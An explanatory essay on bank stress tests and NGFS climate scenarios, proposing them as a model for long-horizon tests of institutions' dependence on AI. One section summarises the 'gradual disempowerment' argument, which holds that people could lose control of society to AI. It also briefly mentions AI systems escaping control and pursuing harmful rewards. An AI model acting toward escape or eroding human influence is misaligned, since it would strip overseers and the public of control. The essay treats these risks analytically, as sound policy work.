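# Climate scenario exercises as a model for long-horizon tests of dependence on AI

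## Stress tests, exploratory scenarios and slow dependence on AI

A stress test estimates how institutions would fare in a specified bad scenario. Bank supervisors use stress tests mainly to find out whether banks have enough capital, meaning shareholders' funds that can absorb losses, to survive a deep recession and keep lending. Supervisors compare each bank's result with a minimum called the hurdle. Most tests look only a few years ahead.

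Since 2019 central banks have also built scenarios for climate change, which causes damage over decades. They mostly run exploratory exercises to learn about a risk, with no hurdle and no direct effect on capital requirements. The best known is the Bank of England's 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES), which used shared scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors.

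Dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) could be a similar risk. Firms and public bodies may hand work to AI gradually, without an alarming change in any one year, until they can no longer do without it. Parts of the design of climate scenario exercises might be reused to test that dependence. Such a test is only a proposal, though, and has to be judged against the regular capital tests that supervisors already know how to run.

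### How a stress test works

The supervisor starts by writing one scenario, with paths for the economic variables that drive bank losses, and giving it to every participating bank. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a global supply shock in which world trade shrinks by a fifth and gas prices quadruple. UK output falls by 5%, unemployment peaks at 8.5%, house prices drop by 28% and Bank Rate, the Bank's policy interest rate, rises to 8%. The scenario is meant to be coherent and severe enough to expose weaknesses, and the Bank does not think any of it is likely. Using the same scenario for every bank lets the Bank compare them and see what happens when all of them are in trouble at once.

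Each bank then estimates how many of its borrowers would default in the scenario, how much it would lose on them, and how much income it would still earn. The Bank of England checks these estimates against its own models. Losses reduce capital, so the next step is to recalculate the capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, adjusted so that risky ones count for more than safe ones. Supervisors look at the lowest point the ratio reaches during the scenario, because a bank that fails in the second year would not survive to benefit from a recovery in the fifth.

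They compare that low point with the hurdle, which is the minimum result (usually a capital ratio) that an institution must keep in the scenario to pass. A bank's capital buffer keeps it above the hurdle. The buffer consists of shareholders' funds that the bank must hold above its minimum to absorb losses.

An invented small bank has lent £1,000 million. Its risk-weighted assets are £500 million and it has £70 million of capital, so its capital ratio starts at 14%. The hurdle is 7%, or £35 million of capital.

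| | Moderate scenario | Severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | £70m (14%) | £70m (14%) |
| Income before losses | +£20m | +£20m |
| Loan losses | −£45m | −£60m |
| Capital at the low point | £45m (9%) | £30m (6%) |
| Distance from the hurdle | £10m above | £5m below |

In the severe scenario the ratio falls by eight percentage points. To end at the 7% minimum, the bank would have to start at 15%, with a buffer of eight points (£40 million). Its buffer is only seven points (£35 million), so the supervisor could tell it to make up the £5 million shortfall. The example keeps risk-weighted assets fixed for simplicity. In a real recession many loans would become riskier, so risk-weighted assets would tend to grow and the ratio would fall further.

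Supervisors also use judgement alongside these sums. The Bank of England (2015) described its stress test as "not a mechanical pass/fail regime". It strongly presumed that a bank below the hurdle must act, and it could also require action from a bank that cleared the hurdle but breached another requirement during the test. The Bank's supervisors also consider a bank's governance and risk management when they set its individual buffer. "Pass-or-fail" is therefore shorthand for a test in which one number strongly influences the supervisors' decision and a bad result has consequences.

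### The Bank of England's two kinds of exercise

The Bank ran its first test of several banks at once in 2014. In October 2015 it published a framework that paired two exercises.

The main test was the annual cyclical scenario, which covered risks from the financial cycle, the long swings in credit and asset prices. Its severity was to rise during a boom and fall once the boom had ended, because market participants tend to think risk is lowest just when credit is growing fastest and prices are highest. A test with a fixed severity, or one that followed the general mood, would therefore be too lenient at the worst moment. All banks and building societies with more than £50 billion of retail deposits took part, seven at the time. In the 2015 test, each bank's highest-quality capital, known as common equity Tier 1 or CET1, had to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Banks also had to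 hold capital of at least 3% of their total exposures, measured without risk weights. The Bank planned to hold the largest, most interconnected banks to a higher standard from then on.

A second exercise, the biennial exploratory scenario, would cover threats that do not rise and fall with the financial cycle. The Bank's examples were persistent deflation, trouble in one kind of lending such as buy-to-let mortgages, and exposure to vulnerable countries. The subject would change each time, and banks with little at stake could stay out.

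The 2015 document listed the results of this second, exploratory exercise among the information that policymakers would use when they set capital buffers. So the decision to give the CBES no hurdle and no direct effect on capital requirements was specific to that exercise and was not required by the original framework.

By 2024 the Bank had run three exploratory exercises under this approach. One covered low interest rates combined with stiffer competition in retail banking, one covered a severe shortage of liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets that banks need to meet withdrawals), and one covered climate change.

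That November the Bank of England replaced the framework. The main test, renamed the Bank Capital Stress Test, now runs every other year, starting in 2025. In the years between, the Bank can run lighter checks, such as desk-based exercises that rely mostly on its own models. Exploratory exercises continue but are no longer called "biennial". The Bank's policy committees decide when to hold one, based on the risks they see and banks' other work. The Bank's public summary, *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*, still described this arrangement in October 2026.

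The Bank made the change partly because banks had built up much more capital since the financial crisis, and it judged that it was learning less from running much the same full test each year. No participating bank had needed to submit a plan to raise capital as a result of a test since 2016. Some banks complained that an 11-month annual cycle might be crowding out other risk management. Academics whom the Bank consulted wanted stress tests to do more to find vulnerabilities and tipping points, as well as to check whether banks have enough capital.

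A flexible timetable lets the Bank respond to a sudden risk without waiting for the next scheduled exercise, but it suits a slow risk less well. If a risk grows slightly each year, there is never a year when it has obviously become urgent, and busy institutions can always find a good reason to postpone the exercise. The old biennial rule at least required the Bank to choose something to explore.

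### How often the tests run now

The first test on the new timetable covered seven banking groups, which together account for 75% of lending to the UK economy, over a five-year scenario. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), their combined CET1 ratio fell from 14.5% to a low of 11.0% in the first year of the scenario, and the Bank did not require any of them to strengthen its capital. In the same report, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee lowered its system-wide benchmark for capital requirements from around 14% of risk-weighted assets to around 13%, measured in Tier 1 capital, which is broader than CET1. It said it did so partly because banks' assets had become less risky on average and some banks had become less important to the system. No capital test was due in the UK in 2026.

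The United States still runs bank stress tests every year. The Federal Reserve (2026) published its latest results on June 24. In a scenario with 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in house prices and a 39% fall in commercial property prices, 32 large banks would lose more than $708 billion in total. Their combined capital ratio would drop by 1.6 percentage points, and every bank would stay above its minimum.

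The Federal Reserve normally uses those results to set each bank's stress capital buffer, which is part of its capital requirement. In February 2026, however, its Board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that take account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). The American test is therefore annual but had no effect on capital requirements in 2026, and the British capital test is no longer annual. Anyone who proposes a slower, exploratory exercise for AI should compare it with this arrangement, not with a system in which a yearly test resets every bank's capital requirement.

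### What it means to depend on AI

AI dependence means relying on AI for a function that people or older systems could no longer perform adequately without it. Heavy use alone does not amount to dependence. A bank that runs all its fraud checks through an AI system does not depend on it if enough trained staff or a working older system could take over.

A function's unaided capacity is the share of its normal workload that could still be done without AI. Suppose an insurer has 100 people who settle 1,000 claims a day, and over ten years AI takes over most of the work while the staff shrinks to 20. If the AI stopped, those 20 might settle 200 claims a day, an unaided capacity of 20%. The real figure could be lower, because they would have spent years checking an AI's decisions and might be slow at making their own. Meanwhile the insurer's costs would have fallen in most of those ten years,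 and its accounts would show rising efficiency.

Financial authorities already worry about a related problem: many institutions rely on the same few suppliers. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers amplifies operational risk, the risk of loss from failures in systems and processes. A supplier's failure would be sudden, but the harm would depend partly on how far its customers had let their ability to work without it lapse in the preceding years.

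### Why some researchers expect harm without a trigger

Much writing about AI risk focuses on an event, such as the misuse of a model or a system's escape from control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any such event, and without AI systems plotting anything.

Their argument starts from the view that the economy, culture and the state currently serve human interests fairly well. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep those citizens educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. So would deliberate control, since a strike achieves little when the employer has a substitute, and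 people without wages have less to spend. Where a system already rewards conduct that harms people, AI might pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the three systems affect one another. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion to favour more replacement. A society might then be unable to use politics to protect its economy, or culture to protect its politics, because people could be losing influence over all three at once. In the extreme case, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

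No step on this path requires anyone to make an obvious mistake. A firm that keeps close human oversight while its rivals drop it may be slower and more expensive, and may lose business to them. Unlike a trained employee, AI can be copied, and using it involves few of the taxes and legal duties that come with employing people. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people expect AI to take over a task, so firms train fewer people for it and fewer people choose to learn it, before the AI can do the work. The resulting shortage of skilled people is then a reason to adopt the AI sooner.

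This last mechanism is the part of their account most relevant to AI dependence. It implies that unaided capacity could start to fall before AI systems are in use, so a supervisor who counted only the systems in operation would notice the decline late.

Kulveit and colleagues think people would not necessarily notice the shift and stop it. In the milder version of their scenario, the economy grows quickly and most people are better off in absolute terms, while their share of income and of decisions shrinks. Prosperity could hide this change, in which case ordinary economic statistics, and presumably a bank's profits, would be poor warning signs.

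All this is inferred from incentives. The paper's long-run figures describe the world before any such change, and they do not show that disempowerment is under way. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. An AI dependence test is a proposed exercise in which institutions assess how they would fare as their dependence on AI grows, and if the AI failed or had to be withdrawn. The case for such a test does not depend on the whole argument, only on the much smaller claim that competing institutions may gradually lose their ability to work without AI even if nobody decides that they should. One can accept that claim and still think that elections, unions and courts would prevent the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

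### The objection from resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes the argument for how passive the people in it are, which is its weakest point. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he observes that in gradual scenarios each loss of human influence makes the next one easier, and nothing counteracts it.

History suggests that something would interrupt a gradual slide into dependence on AI. The Luddites smashed power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers' unions have already bargained and struck over AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled and so may organise better than the weavers did. A single worldwide slide also looks unlikely because the European Union regulates markets and protects employment more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly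 controls its economy. Jedlička expects futures that branch, stall or reverse.

This is a serious difficulty for the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power would buy off or outflank the resistance, but they assert this more than they show it. The objection has less force against dependence inside particular institutions. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance also needs a visible target. Workers could see the loom that had taken their livelihood. A revolt over an insurer's decision to stop training claims assessors is harder to picture, though the missing jobs might eventually provoke one. Jedlička's paper also describes lock-in, where sunk costs and settled routines make earlier choices hard to undo, and lock-in makes dependence worse.

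The objection counts against any test scenario that follows a single smooth line. A sensible set of scenarios would include a late backlash, in which a government bans some use of AI or forces a product off the market. Institutions that had let their ability to work without AI decline would then lose, perhaps within weeks, a tool they could not replace, and the resistance would trigger the harm instead of preventing it.

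### Detecting the build-up in time

A current capital test would put the insurer with 20 remaining staff, or a bank like it, through a five-year scenario that includes a recession. The AI would keep working throughout unless someone had written a failure into the scenario. Lower staff costs raise the income that offsets losses, so the more dependent firm may well end up with the higher capital ratio. The hurdle would catch a shortage of capital but not a shortage of people who know how to do the job, because the ratio doesn't count them.

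Supervisors could write an AI failure into the scenario, and some are moving in roughly that direction. The Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). AI turmoil is also among the options for its next exploratory scenario covering the whole financial system, though Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) quotes a source who said nothing had been decided. Both plans concern shocks, which would show how dependent institutions are today. If supervisors repeated the same shock every two years, they might see a trend. But they would still learn little about how dependent institutions expect to be in fifteen years, or whether each is counting on the others to keep the skills it is letting go.

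Unaided capacity is slow to rebuild. An insurer that discovers the problem while half its experienced assessors are still at work can keep them and have them train others. If it finds out after they have retired, it has to start again with hardly anyone to teach. A warning is therefore useful only if it comes before they retire, when the losses are still hypothetical and the savings from AI are real. Regular tests with a hurdle can make institutions act, but they look only a few years ahead and measure capital. Exploratory exercises can look decades ahead and measure other things, but they have no hurdle to fail. Which kind of test could detect growing dependence on AI in time to act?

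## How the NGFS builds climate scenarios that run for decades

An exercise that looks decades ahead needs a description of those decades detailed enough for a bank to estimate its losses. Central banks had no such description for climate change when they launched the NGFS in December 2017. By November 2025 the NGFS had 148 member central banks and supervisors (NGFS, 2025). Since 2020 it has published free scenarios that run to 2100, which have no equivalent for AI. The Bank of England adapted three of these scenarios for the CBES.

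The scenarios cover two sources of loss. Transition risk is the risk of loss from the economy's move away from carbon, for instance when a new tax bankrupts a coal company that owes a bank money. Physical risk is the risk of loss from the effects of warming, such as floods, storms and lower output. Rapid emissions cuts raise transition risk now and lower physical risk later.

No single model covers all of this, so the NGFS and its academic partners run several and pass the results of each to the next.

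| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy narrative | Governments' policies and targets, and a story about future ambition | Emissions limits with dates |
| Three energy and land-use models | Emissions limits, population, economic growth, technology costs | Energy mix, land use, emissions, a carbon price |
| MAGICC, a climate model | Emissions | Global temperature |
| Damage function | Temperature and, in the latest version, rainfall | Lost economic output, by country |
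| NiGEM, a model of the world economy | Energy use, carbon revenue, lost output | GDP, inflation, unemployment, interest rates, share prices |

### From a policy story to a temperature

In the Net Zero 2050 scenario, governments adopt ambitious climate policies at once, and the world's net emissions of carbon dioxide reach zero around 2050. The modellers take the targets that governments had published by March 2024, assume that countries with a net-zero target meet it, and add a worldwide limit that brings total net emissions to zero by mid-century (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025, *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*). All the scenarios share the same background, in which the world's population reaches 9.5 billion in 2050 and its annual output grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050.

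Researchers then put these limits and projections into three integrated assessment models, which combine the energy system with farming and land use. Each model includes the cost of building and running coal plants, solar farms and other technologies, and limits on how fast each technology can expand. Given an emissions limit, REMIND-MAgPIE calculates the path with the highest human welfare, and MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM calculates the cheapest energy system that meets the limit. GCAM also keeps costs down, but its simulated investors can foresee only the near future.

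These calculations also produce a carbon price, which is the cost of avoiding the last tonne of carbon dioxide needed to stay within the limit. Economists call it a shadow price because it stands in for every kind of climate policy, including regulation and subsidies, and people need not pay it. In REMIND-MAgPIE's version of Net Zero 2050, it rises from $98 a tonne in 2025 to $294 in 2035, according to the NGFS (2024) presentation of Phase V, its fifth and latest set of long-term scenarios. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a price of $294 would add nearly $300 to the cost of each megawatt-hour.

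The NGFS uses three models because nobody knows which is closest to the truth, and their results differ. Carbon prices in 2050 range from $450 to $1,500 a tonne across models and regions. Crop prices roughly double by 2035 and more than triple by 2050 in GCAM, but stay fairly stable in the other two models. The NGFS (2025) explains that GCAM adds the price of emissions directly to the cost of growing food. A bank with many loans to food companies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same scenario, depending on which model it picked.

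In REMIND-MAgPIE and MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, everyone knows the future and plans for it. This causes a problem in scenarios such as Delayed Transition, where governments adopt no new policies until 2030 and then adopt strict ones, because investors in the model would prepare for those policies in advance. The modellers therefore have to solve the years before and after 2030 separately.

The emissions then go into MAGICC, which produces a range of possible temperatures for each emissions path. In Net Zero 2050, the median temperature peaks at about 1.7°C above pre-industrial levels around mid-century and falls to 1.4°C by 2100. The later stages use this median, although there is an even chance that the same emissions would produce more warming than they assume.

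### From a temperature to economic losses

A damage function is an equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output. Under the Phase V function, world output in 2050 is about 7% lower in the Net Zero 2050 scenario than it would be if the climate did not change.

The last model in the chain is NiGEM, which belongs to Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research. It combines this damage with the effects of the transition and produces the variables that banks need. In Net Zero 2050, the transition lowers world GDP by up to 1.6% in 2050. The disruption is greater in the early years. American share prices fall by 6% to 15% when carbon pricing begins, depending on which energy model supplied the inputs, and inflation in Europe and the United States rises by up to two percentage points.

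Some of these results depend on choices that have little to do with climate. The modellers assume that in Net Zero 2050 governments invest half their carbon revenue and use the other half to pay down debt. In Fragmented World, where policy is late and uneven, governments return all their carbon revenue through tax cuts. Business confidence also falls in this scenario in 2031 and 2032, because the modellers raise the return investors demand by one percentage point.

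In NiGEM, trade and monetary policy also do not react to the output that each country loses to warming, so the damage does not spread to the country's trading partners. This is a large omission for a bank that lends internationally, because a loss that spreads can hurt borrowers in places that the weather did not damage.

### Three futures compared

Phase V contains seven scenarios. *NGFS long-term scenarios, narratives and key findings* (Hayez, Lécuyer and colleagues, 2025) examines three that differ sharply in who acts and when.

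| | Net Zero 2050 | Fragmented World | Current Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New climate policy | Everywhere, at once | After 2030, only in countries with net-zero targets, which get 80% of the way | None |
| Warming in 2100 | 1.4°C, after a peak of 1.7°C | 2.4°C | 3.0°C |
| World GDP lost to the transition in 2050 | Up to 1.6% | Under 1% | None |
| World GDP lost to gradual warming in 2050 | About 7% | About 12–13% | About 15% |

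The bottom row comes from a damage function based on a paper that *Nature* has since retracted. The other rows do not depend on it.

In the Current Policies scenario, fossil fuels still supply about 67% of the world's primary energy in 2050, compared with around 20% in Net Zero 2050. Hayez and colleagues note that Current Policies brings relatively few disruptions in the short term but unprecedented losses in the long term. Of the three scenarios, it most resembles a slow growth of AI dependence, because a bank that looked only five years ahead would find it the most comfortable.

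Losses from the transition are smaller in Fragmented World than in Net Zero 2050 only because governments do less to cut emissions. Hayez and colleagues still judge fragmented action more costly and less fair than coordinated action. Carbon prices differ widely between countries, which distorts trade, and countries that pay to cut emissions still suffer much of the warming caused by those that don't.

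Of the other four scenarios, Low Demand adds large changes in people's energy use to the net-zero target, and warming ends at 1.1°C. In Below 2°C, policy tightens gradually and warming reaches 1.8°C. Warming reaches 1.7°C in Delayed Transition. In Nationally Determined Contributions, governments meet their pledges for 2030 and warming reaches 2.3°C.

The NGFS estimates the damage from droughts, heatwaves, floods and cyclones separately. In a bad year around 2050, these would cost over 8% of world GDP in the Current Policies scenario and under 4% in the Net Zero 2050 scenario. The NGFS warns users not to add these figures to the losses from gradual warming, because the Phase V damage function already includes some of the effect of extreme rain.

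### Why the scenarios carry no probabilities

The NGFS does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. It says they explore plausible futures, "neither the most probable nor the most desirable", and are not forecasts. Much depends on what governments choose to do over several decades, and there is no record of similar cases from which to estimate the odds. A central bank that gave Net Zero 2050 a 10% chance would also appear to be judging its own government's promises.

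Without probabilities, though, a bank cannot calculate an expected loss. Suppose it would lose £20 million in Net Zero 2050, £50 million in Fragmented World and £90 million in Current Policies. If it thinks their chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, its expected loss is £43 million. If it reverses those odds, the expected loss is £64 million. The scenarios give it no basis for choosing between these odds, so a manager who wants a low expected loss can pick the odds that produce one.

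According to the think tank Carbon Tracker, the NGFS suggests that users either hire experts to give opinions or infer expectations from markets. Some investors supply their own view. In its outlook, *Climate transition*, one asset manager expects a mix of Fragmented World and Delayed Transition, and considers Fragmented World more likely than it did a year before.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C in 2100. The NGFS's Current Policies scenario, at 3.0°C, is only slightly hotter than this independent central estimate, so a bank would be wrong to treat it as a remote worst case.

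Capital tests also lack precise probabilities, but this matters less because the supervisor's choice of scenario and hurdle determines how much protection banks must have. The seven NGFS scenarios have no probabilities or hurdle attached, so a bank can study the scenarios without preparing for any of them.

### One temperature, three different losses

Damage functions can produce very different estimates even from the same warming and the same immediate harm. The most important difference between them is how long the harm lasts.

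An invented country warms by 1°C over 20 years, or 0.05°C a year. Each year's warming cuts output by 0.15% that year, and the loss is permanent. The only question is whether the same 0.05°C also causes further cuts in later years.

| How long each year's warming keeps causing cuts | Number of cuts after 20 years | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 3% |
| 5 years | 90 | 13.5% |
| Indefinitely | 210 | 31.5% |

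In the five-year case, the warming of the first 16 years has caused all five of its cuts, which makes 80. The warming of the last four years has so far caused four, three, two and one, which makes ten more. If warming stopped that day, another ten cuts would still follow and take a further 1.5% of output. In the indefinite case, the first year's warming has caused 20 cuts, the second year's 19, and so on down to one. (Adding up the cuts overstates the totals somewhat, because each one applies to a smaller economy.)

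All three versions give the same result for the first year. To tell them apart, a researcher has to detect the small effect of one year's weather in economic data from several years later, when recessions, wars and changes of government have also affected the data. Ju and colleagues call the persistence of these effects an unresolved question.

The three damage functions that the NGFS used in Phase I showed some of this disagreement. From Phase II it used only one, based on work by Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz, because the climate projections and energy models already produced a wide range of results. Dropping the other two made the scenarios easier to use, but it also meant that a flaw in one piece of research could affect the estimated physical losses in every scenario.

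For Phase V the NGFS switched to a function by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, who had compared economic output with weather in regions within countries between 1979 and 2019. Besides average temperature, the function includes day-to-day swings in temperature, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain. It allows their effects on output to persist for up to ten years.

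The estimated loss in 2050 under the Current Policies scenario rose from about 5% of world output to about 15%. Only 1.5 percentage points of that increase came from higher projected temperatures. In a separate overview dated November 5, 2024, the NGFS (2024) attributed the revision mostly to the longer-lasting effects. ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios* calculates that the new loss estimates are two to four times as large as the old ones, depending on the scenario, and places them in the upper range of published estimates.

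A loss of this kind does not mean that the economy shrinks. The NGFS expects world output to grow by 215% between now and 2100 without climate change. A 30% loss from that larger economy, which is its estimate for Current Policies, would still leave output about 120% higher than today. (The NGFS's own presentation gives the figure as more than 150%, which does not fit its other two numbers.)

A function fitted to past data also cannot include extremes that nobody has yet experienced, and it leaves out sea-level rise. It doesn't account for future adaptation either, which could make the true losses smaller.

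### The retraction of the Kotz paper

*Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change* on April 17, 2024. The paper's main result was that past emissions and the warming already on its way would leave world income 19% lower by about 2050 than it would otherwise have been. The NGFS adopted the paper's damage function less than seven months later, in its Phase V release of November 2024. Kotz and Wenz were both on the academic team that the NGFS thanked for building the scenarios.

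In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found that the results depended heavily on faulty economic data for one country, Uzbekistan. Removing that data reduced the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Christof Schötz argued that the paper had understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and economic fortunes and so are not independent evidence.

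The NGFS told users about the critiques in an August 22, 2025, notice on its website. It said the paper's authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results", that the new version still had to go through peer review, and that any necessary updates would come in future scenarios.

The NGFS (2025) published a longer notice on November 7, in a set of explanatory documents, and no longer described the impact as limited. It asked users to bear the academic debate in mind and listed the outputs that depended on the paper, including every Phase V result for physical losses from NiGEM and every result that combined physical and transition losses. Carbon prices, energy use and other transition results were unaffected, as were all earlier phases. The NGFS also reminded banks that they remained responsible for their own risk management.

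*Nature* retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. Kotz and colleagues had corrected the Uzbek data and allowed for links between neighbouring regions. They accepted that the changes were too large for an ordinary correction. Their revised estimate of the loss by mid-century was 17%, close to the original 19%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%.

The similar central estimate is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relied on the old one, although the revision also changed the statistical method and had not passed peer review at the time of the retraction. The wider range matters more, because a bank that used the single published number could not see how uncertain it was.

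The choice of damage function also determines how strong the economic case for early action looks by 2050. With the Phase V function, warming and the transition together reduce world output by about 9% in Net Zero 2050 and 15% in Current Policies, a gap of roughly six percentage points. With the previous function, warming alone would reduce output by about 2% and 5% respectively, and including the cost of the transition leaves a gap of only one to two points. The comparison is rough because the two phases also differ in other ways. Early action would look better by 2100 under either function, but few bank loans last that long.

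Shared scenarios still had advantages in this episode. If every bank had chosen its own damage function, some would have picked this one anyway, and supervisors could not have compared the results. Because the scenarios were public and documented, the NGFS could identify exactly which numbers were affected. But it had built a single new paper into a worldwide standard within months, and had dropped the range of damage functions that would have limited the harm.

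### The charge that the scenarios are too mild

Economists argued that the Kotz losses rested on bad data, while other critics thought that climate scenarios were far too optimistic. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, published in July 2023, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter argued that the models used across finance left out many of the worst effects of warming, including tipping points, mass migration and conflict. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing by itself and is very hard to restore.

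The actuaries returned to the subject in January 2025 with the report *Planetary Solvency*. Carbon Tracker quotes Sandy Trust, who co-wrote it, comparing the NGFS's approach to assessing the risk of the *Titanic* hitting an iceberg without considering that the ship could sink. Carbon Tracker also cites economic papers reviewed by Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, in which 4°C of warming reduces output by an average of only 4.2%. That would be less than the fall in UK output in the Bank of England's latest capital test, which is hard to believe for a world so much hotter than any modern economy has experienced.

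Sustainable Finance Lab's *NGFS climate scenarios underestimate the impact of climate change* says an earlier NGFS estimate of a 15% to 20% loss of GDP in 2100 is almost certainly a lower bound. It warns that such numbers could give banks a reason to delay. It proposes supplementing the energy models with models that don't assume an economy always tends towards equilibrium.

The NGFS accepts much of this. In its presentation of Phase V, it states that the scenarios leave out tipping points and advises against using them alone to decide whether climate action is worth the cost. In its November 2025 documents, it argues that tipping points often unfold over centuries, beyond the scenarios' horizon, and are too uncertain to model explicitly. The climate models behind its estimates of physical hazards do include some of the relevant processes, such as the Atlantic currents that warm Europe and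 the loss of Arctic sea ice. The NGFS has also added a version of Current Policies in which the climate responds more strongly to emissions than scientists currently expect.

This answer is reasonable for an ice sheet that melts over several hundred years, but weaker for a change that could begin to do harm within decades. Uncertainty is also a poor reason to leave a danger out of an exercise meant to explore dangers. If the modellers leave an effect out, a bank that uses the published numbers will in practice treat its losses as zero.

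Conflict and migration are even harder to model. The NGFS lists both among the ways warming could hurt the economy, but no stage of its chain models them separately. A damage function fitted to past data may capture some of the economic effects of past unrest, but it can't predict what would happen if large regions became too hot to live in.

The two sets of critics can both be right, since a published loss can be too high because of faulty data and still leave out the worst possibilities. Ranges would help with both problems, and a report summarized in Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* recommends that regulators publish them instead of single estimates and pay more attention to extreme outcomes. The NGFS could also describe some dangers in words and ask banks to consider them without estimating a loss. The results would be harder to compare, but the exercise would at least include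 those dangers.

### Why the NGFS added short-term scenarios

In May 2025 the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, which run only to 2030. Livio Stracca of the European Central Bank, who leads the NGFS's work on scenarios, said in ESG News' *NGFS Unveils First-Ever Climate Risk Tool for Short-Term Economic Stress Testing* that the new scenarios show more immediate effects, over a period suited to investment decisions and supervision. Banks typically plan for a few years at a time, and many of their loans will be repaid long before 2050. The long-term scenarios also describe gradual change, unlike the sudden crises in which banks tend to fail.

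Emambakhsh (2026), in *NGFS Scenarios In Action*, describes the long-term scenarios as a way to study structural trends and the short-term ones as a way to study rare, severe shocks and the business cycle. There are four:

- In Highway to Paris, carbon prices rise gradually and governments invest the revenue in green technology, which keeps the economic cost low.
- In Sudden Wake-Up Call, governments delay until 2027 and then act abruptly. Inflation in the European Union rises by about three percentage points.
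- In Disasters and Policy Stagnation, droughts, heatwaves and wildfires in 2026 precede floods and storms in 2027. EU output falls by almost 5%, a blow comparable to the 2009 financial crisis, and Africa's by 12.5%.
- In Diverging Realities, only advanced economies pursue net zero, and disasters elsewhere interrupt the supply of minerals that they need for it.

The modellers wrote these disasters as a specific sequence of events and traced the effects through supply chains. They did not use the Kotz damage function, so the retraction did not affect these results. Unlike the NiGEM estimates of long-run damage, the short-term scenarios let harm in one region spread to others through trade and finance.

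European authorities had already improvised something similar in an exercise that looked eight years ahead. They combined climate shocks with the recession from the EU's 2023 bank stress test, partly because the NGFS's scenarios did not reflect economic conditions at the time.

The shorter horizon removes the trade-off at the centre of the long-term scenarios. Carbon Tracker cites the NGFS's technical documentation, according to which the transition has little or no effect on physical risk within the period. Emissions cuts in 2027, for example, will barely change the weather in 2030. The new scenarios can show a bank whether it would survive a few bad years, but not how today's decisions add up over several decades, which is why the NGFS has kept both sets.

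### Waiting for Phase VI

The NGFS released five sets of long-term scenarios between 2020 and 2024, then moved to a two-year cycle to give modellers more time to improve them. Phase VI is due in 2026. Hayez and colleagues say it will contain new estimates of physical risk and reflect recent changes in climate policy and geopolitics. *NGFS VI*, a project page from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), lists December 31, 2026 as the end date for the current work and mentions further changes to the framework in 2027.

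The NGFS had not published the new set by October 19, 2026, the date of the newest item on its publications list. In July it had named improving its long-term and short-term scenarios as one of its priorities for 2026 and 2027. Until Phase VI is published, the most recent long-term estimates of physical losses are still those based on the retracted paper.

The rest of Phase V is also becoming outdated. It leaves out climate policies adopted after March 2024. In Net Zero 2050, the world begins to act decisively by 2025, which did not happen, and the sharp fall in share prices meant to test a bank's investments occurs in 2023. Each year of delay also means that emissions must fall faster afterwards. The carbon price needed in 2035 was about $50 a tonne higher in Phase V than in the set published a year earlier, and Hayez and colleagues now call Net Zero 2050 only "as orderly as still possible".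 Climate scientists have run into the same problem. Even the lowest path in the new emissions scenarios in IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

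## How the Bank of England's 2021 exercise was designed

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) published its second set of climate scenarios on June 7, 2021. The next day, the Bank of England launched its Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES), which adapted three of them. The CBES estimates of damage from warming came from a function by Kalkuhl and Wenz that predates the Kotz paper, so that paper's later retraction does not affect them.

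The exercise took almost two and a half years from proposal to results. The Bank of England published the proposal in December 2019 and announced in November 2020 that it was restarting the work (Bank of England, 2020). Participants had until October 13, 2021, to send in their first answers. A second round followed in February 2022, and the results came out on May 24.

### Aims and participants

The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) gives three aims:

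- to measure how exposed the participants, and the financial system as a whole, are to climate risk;
- to understand how climate change challenges participants' business models, how they would probably respond, and what those responses would mean for the supply of loans and insurance;
- to help participants manage climate risk better, partly by getting them to talk to the companies they finance.

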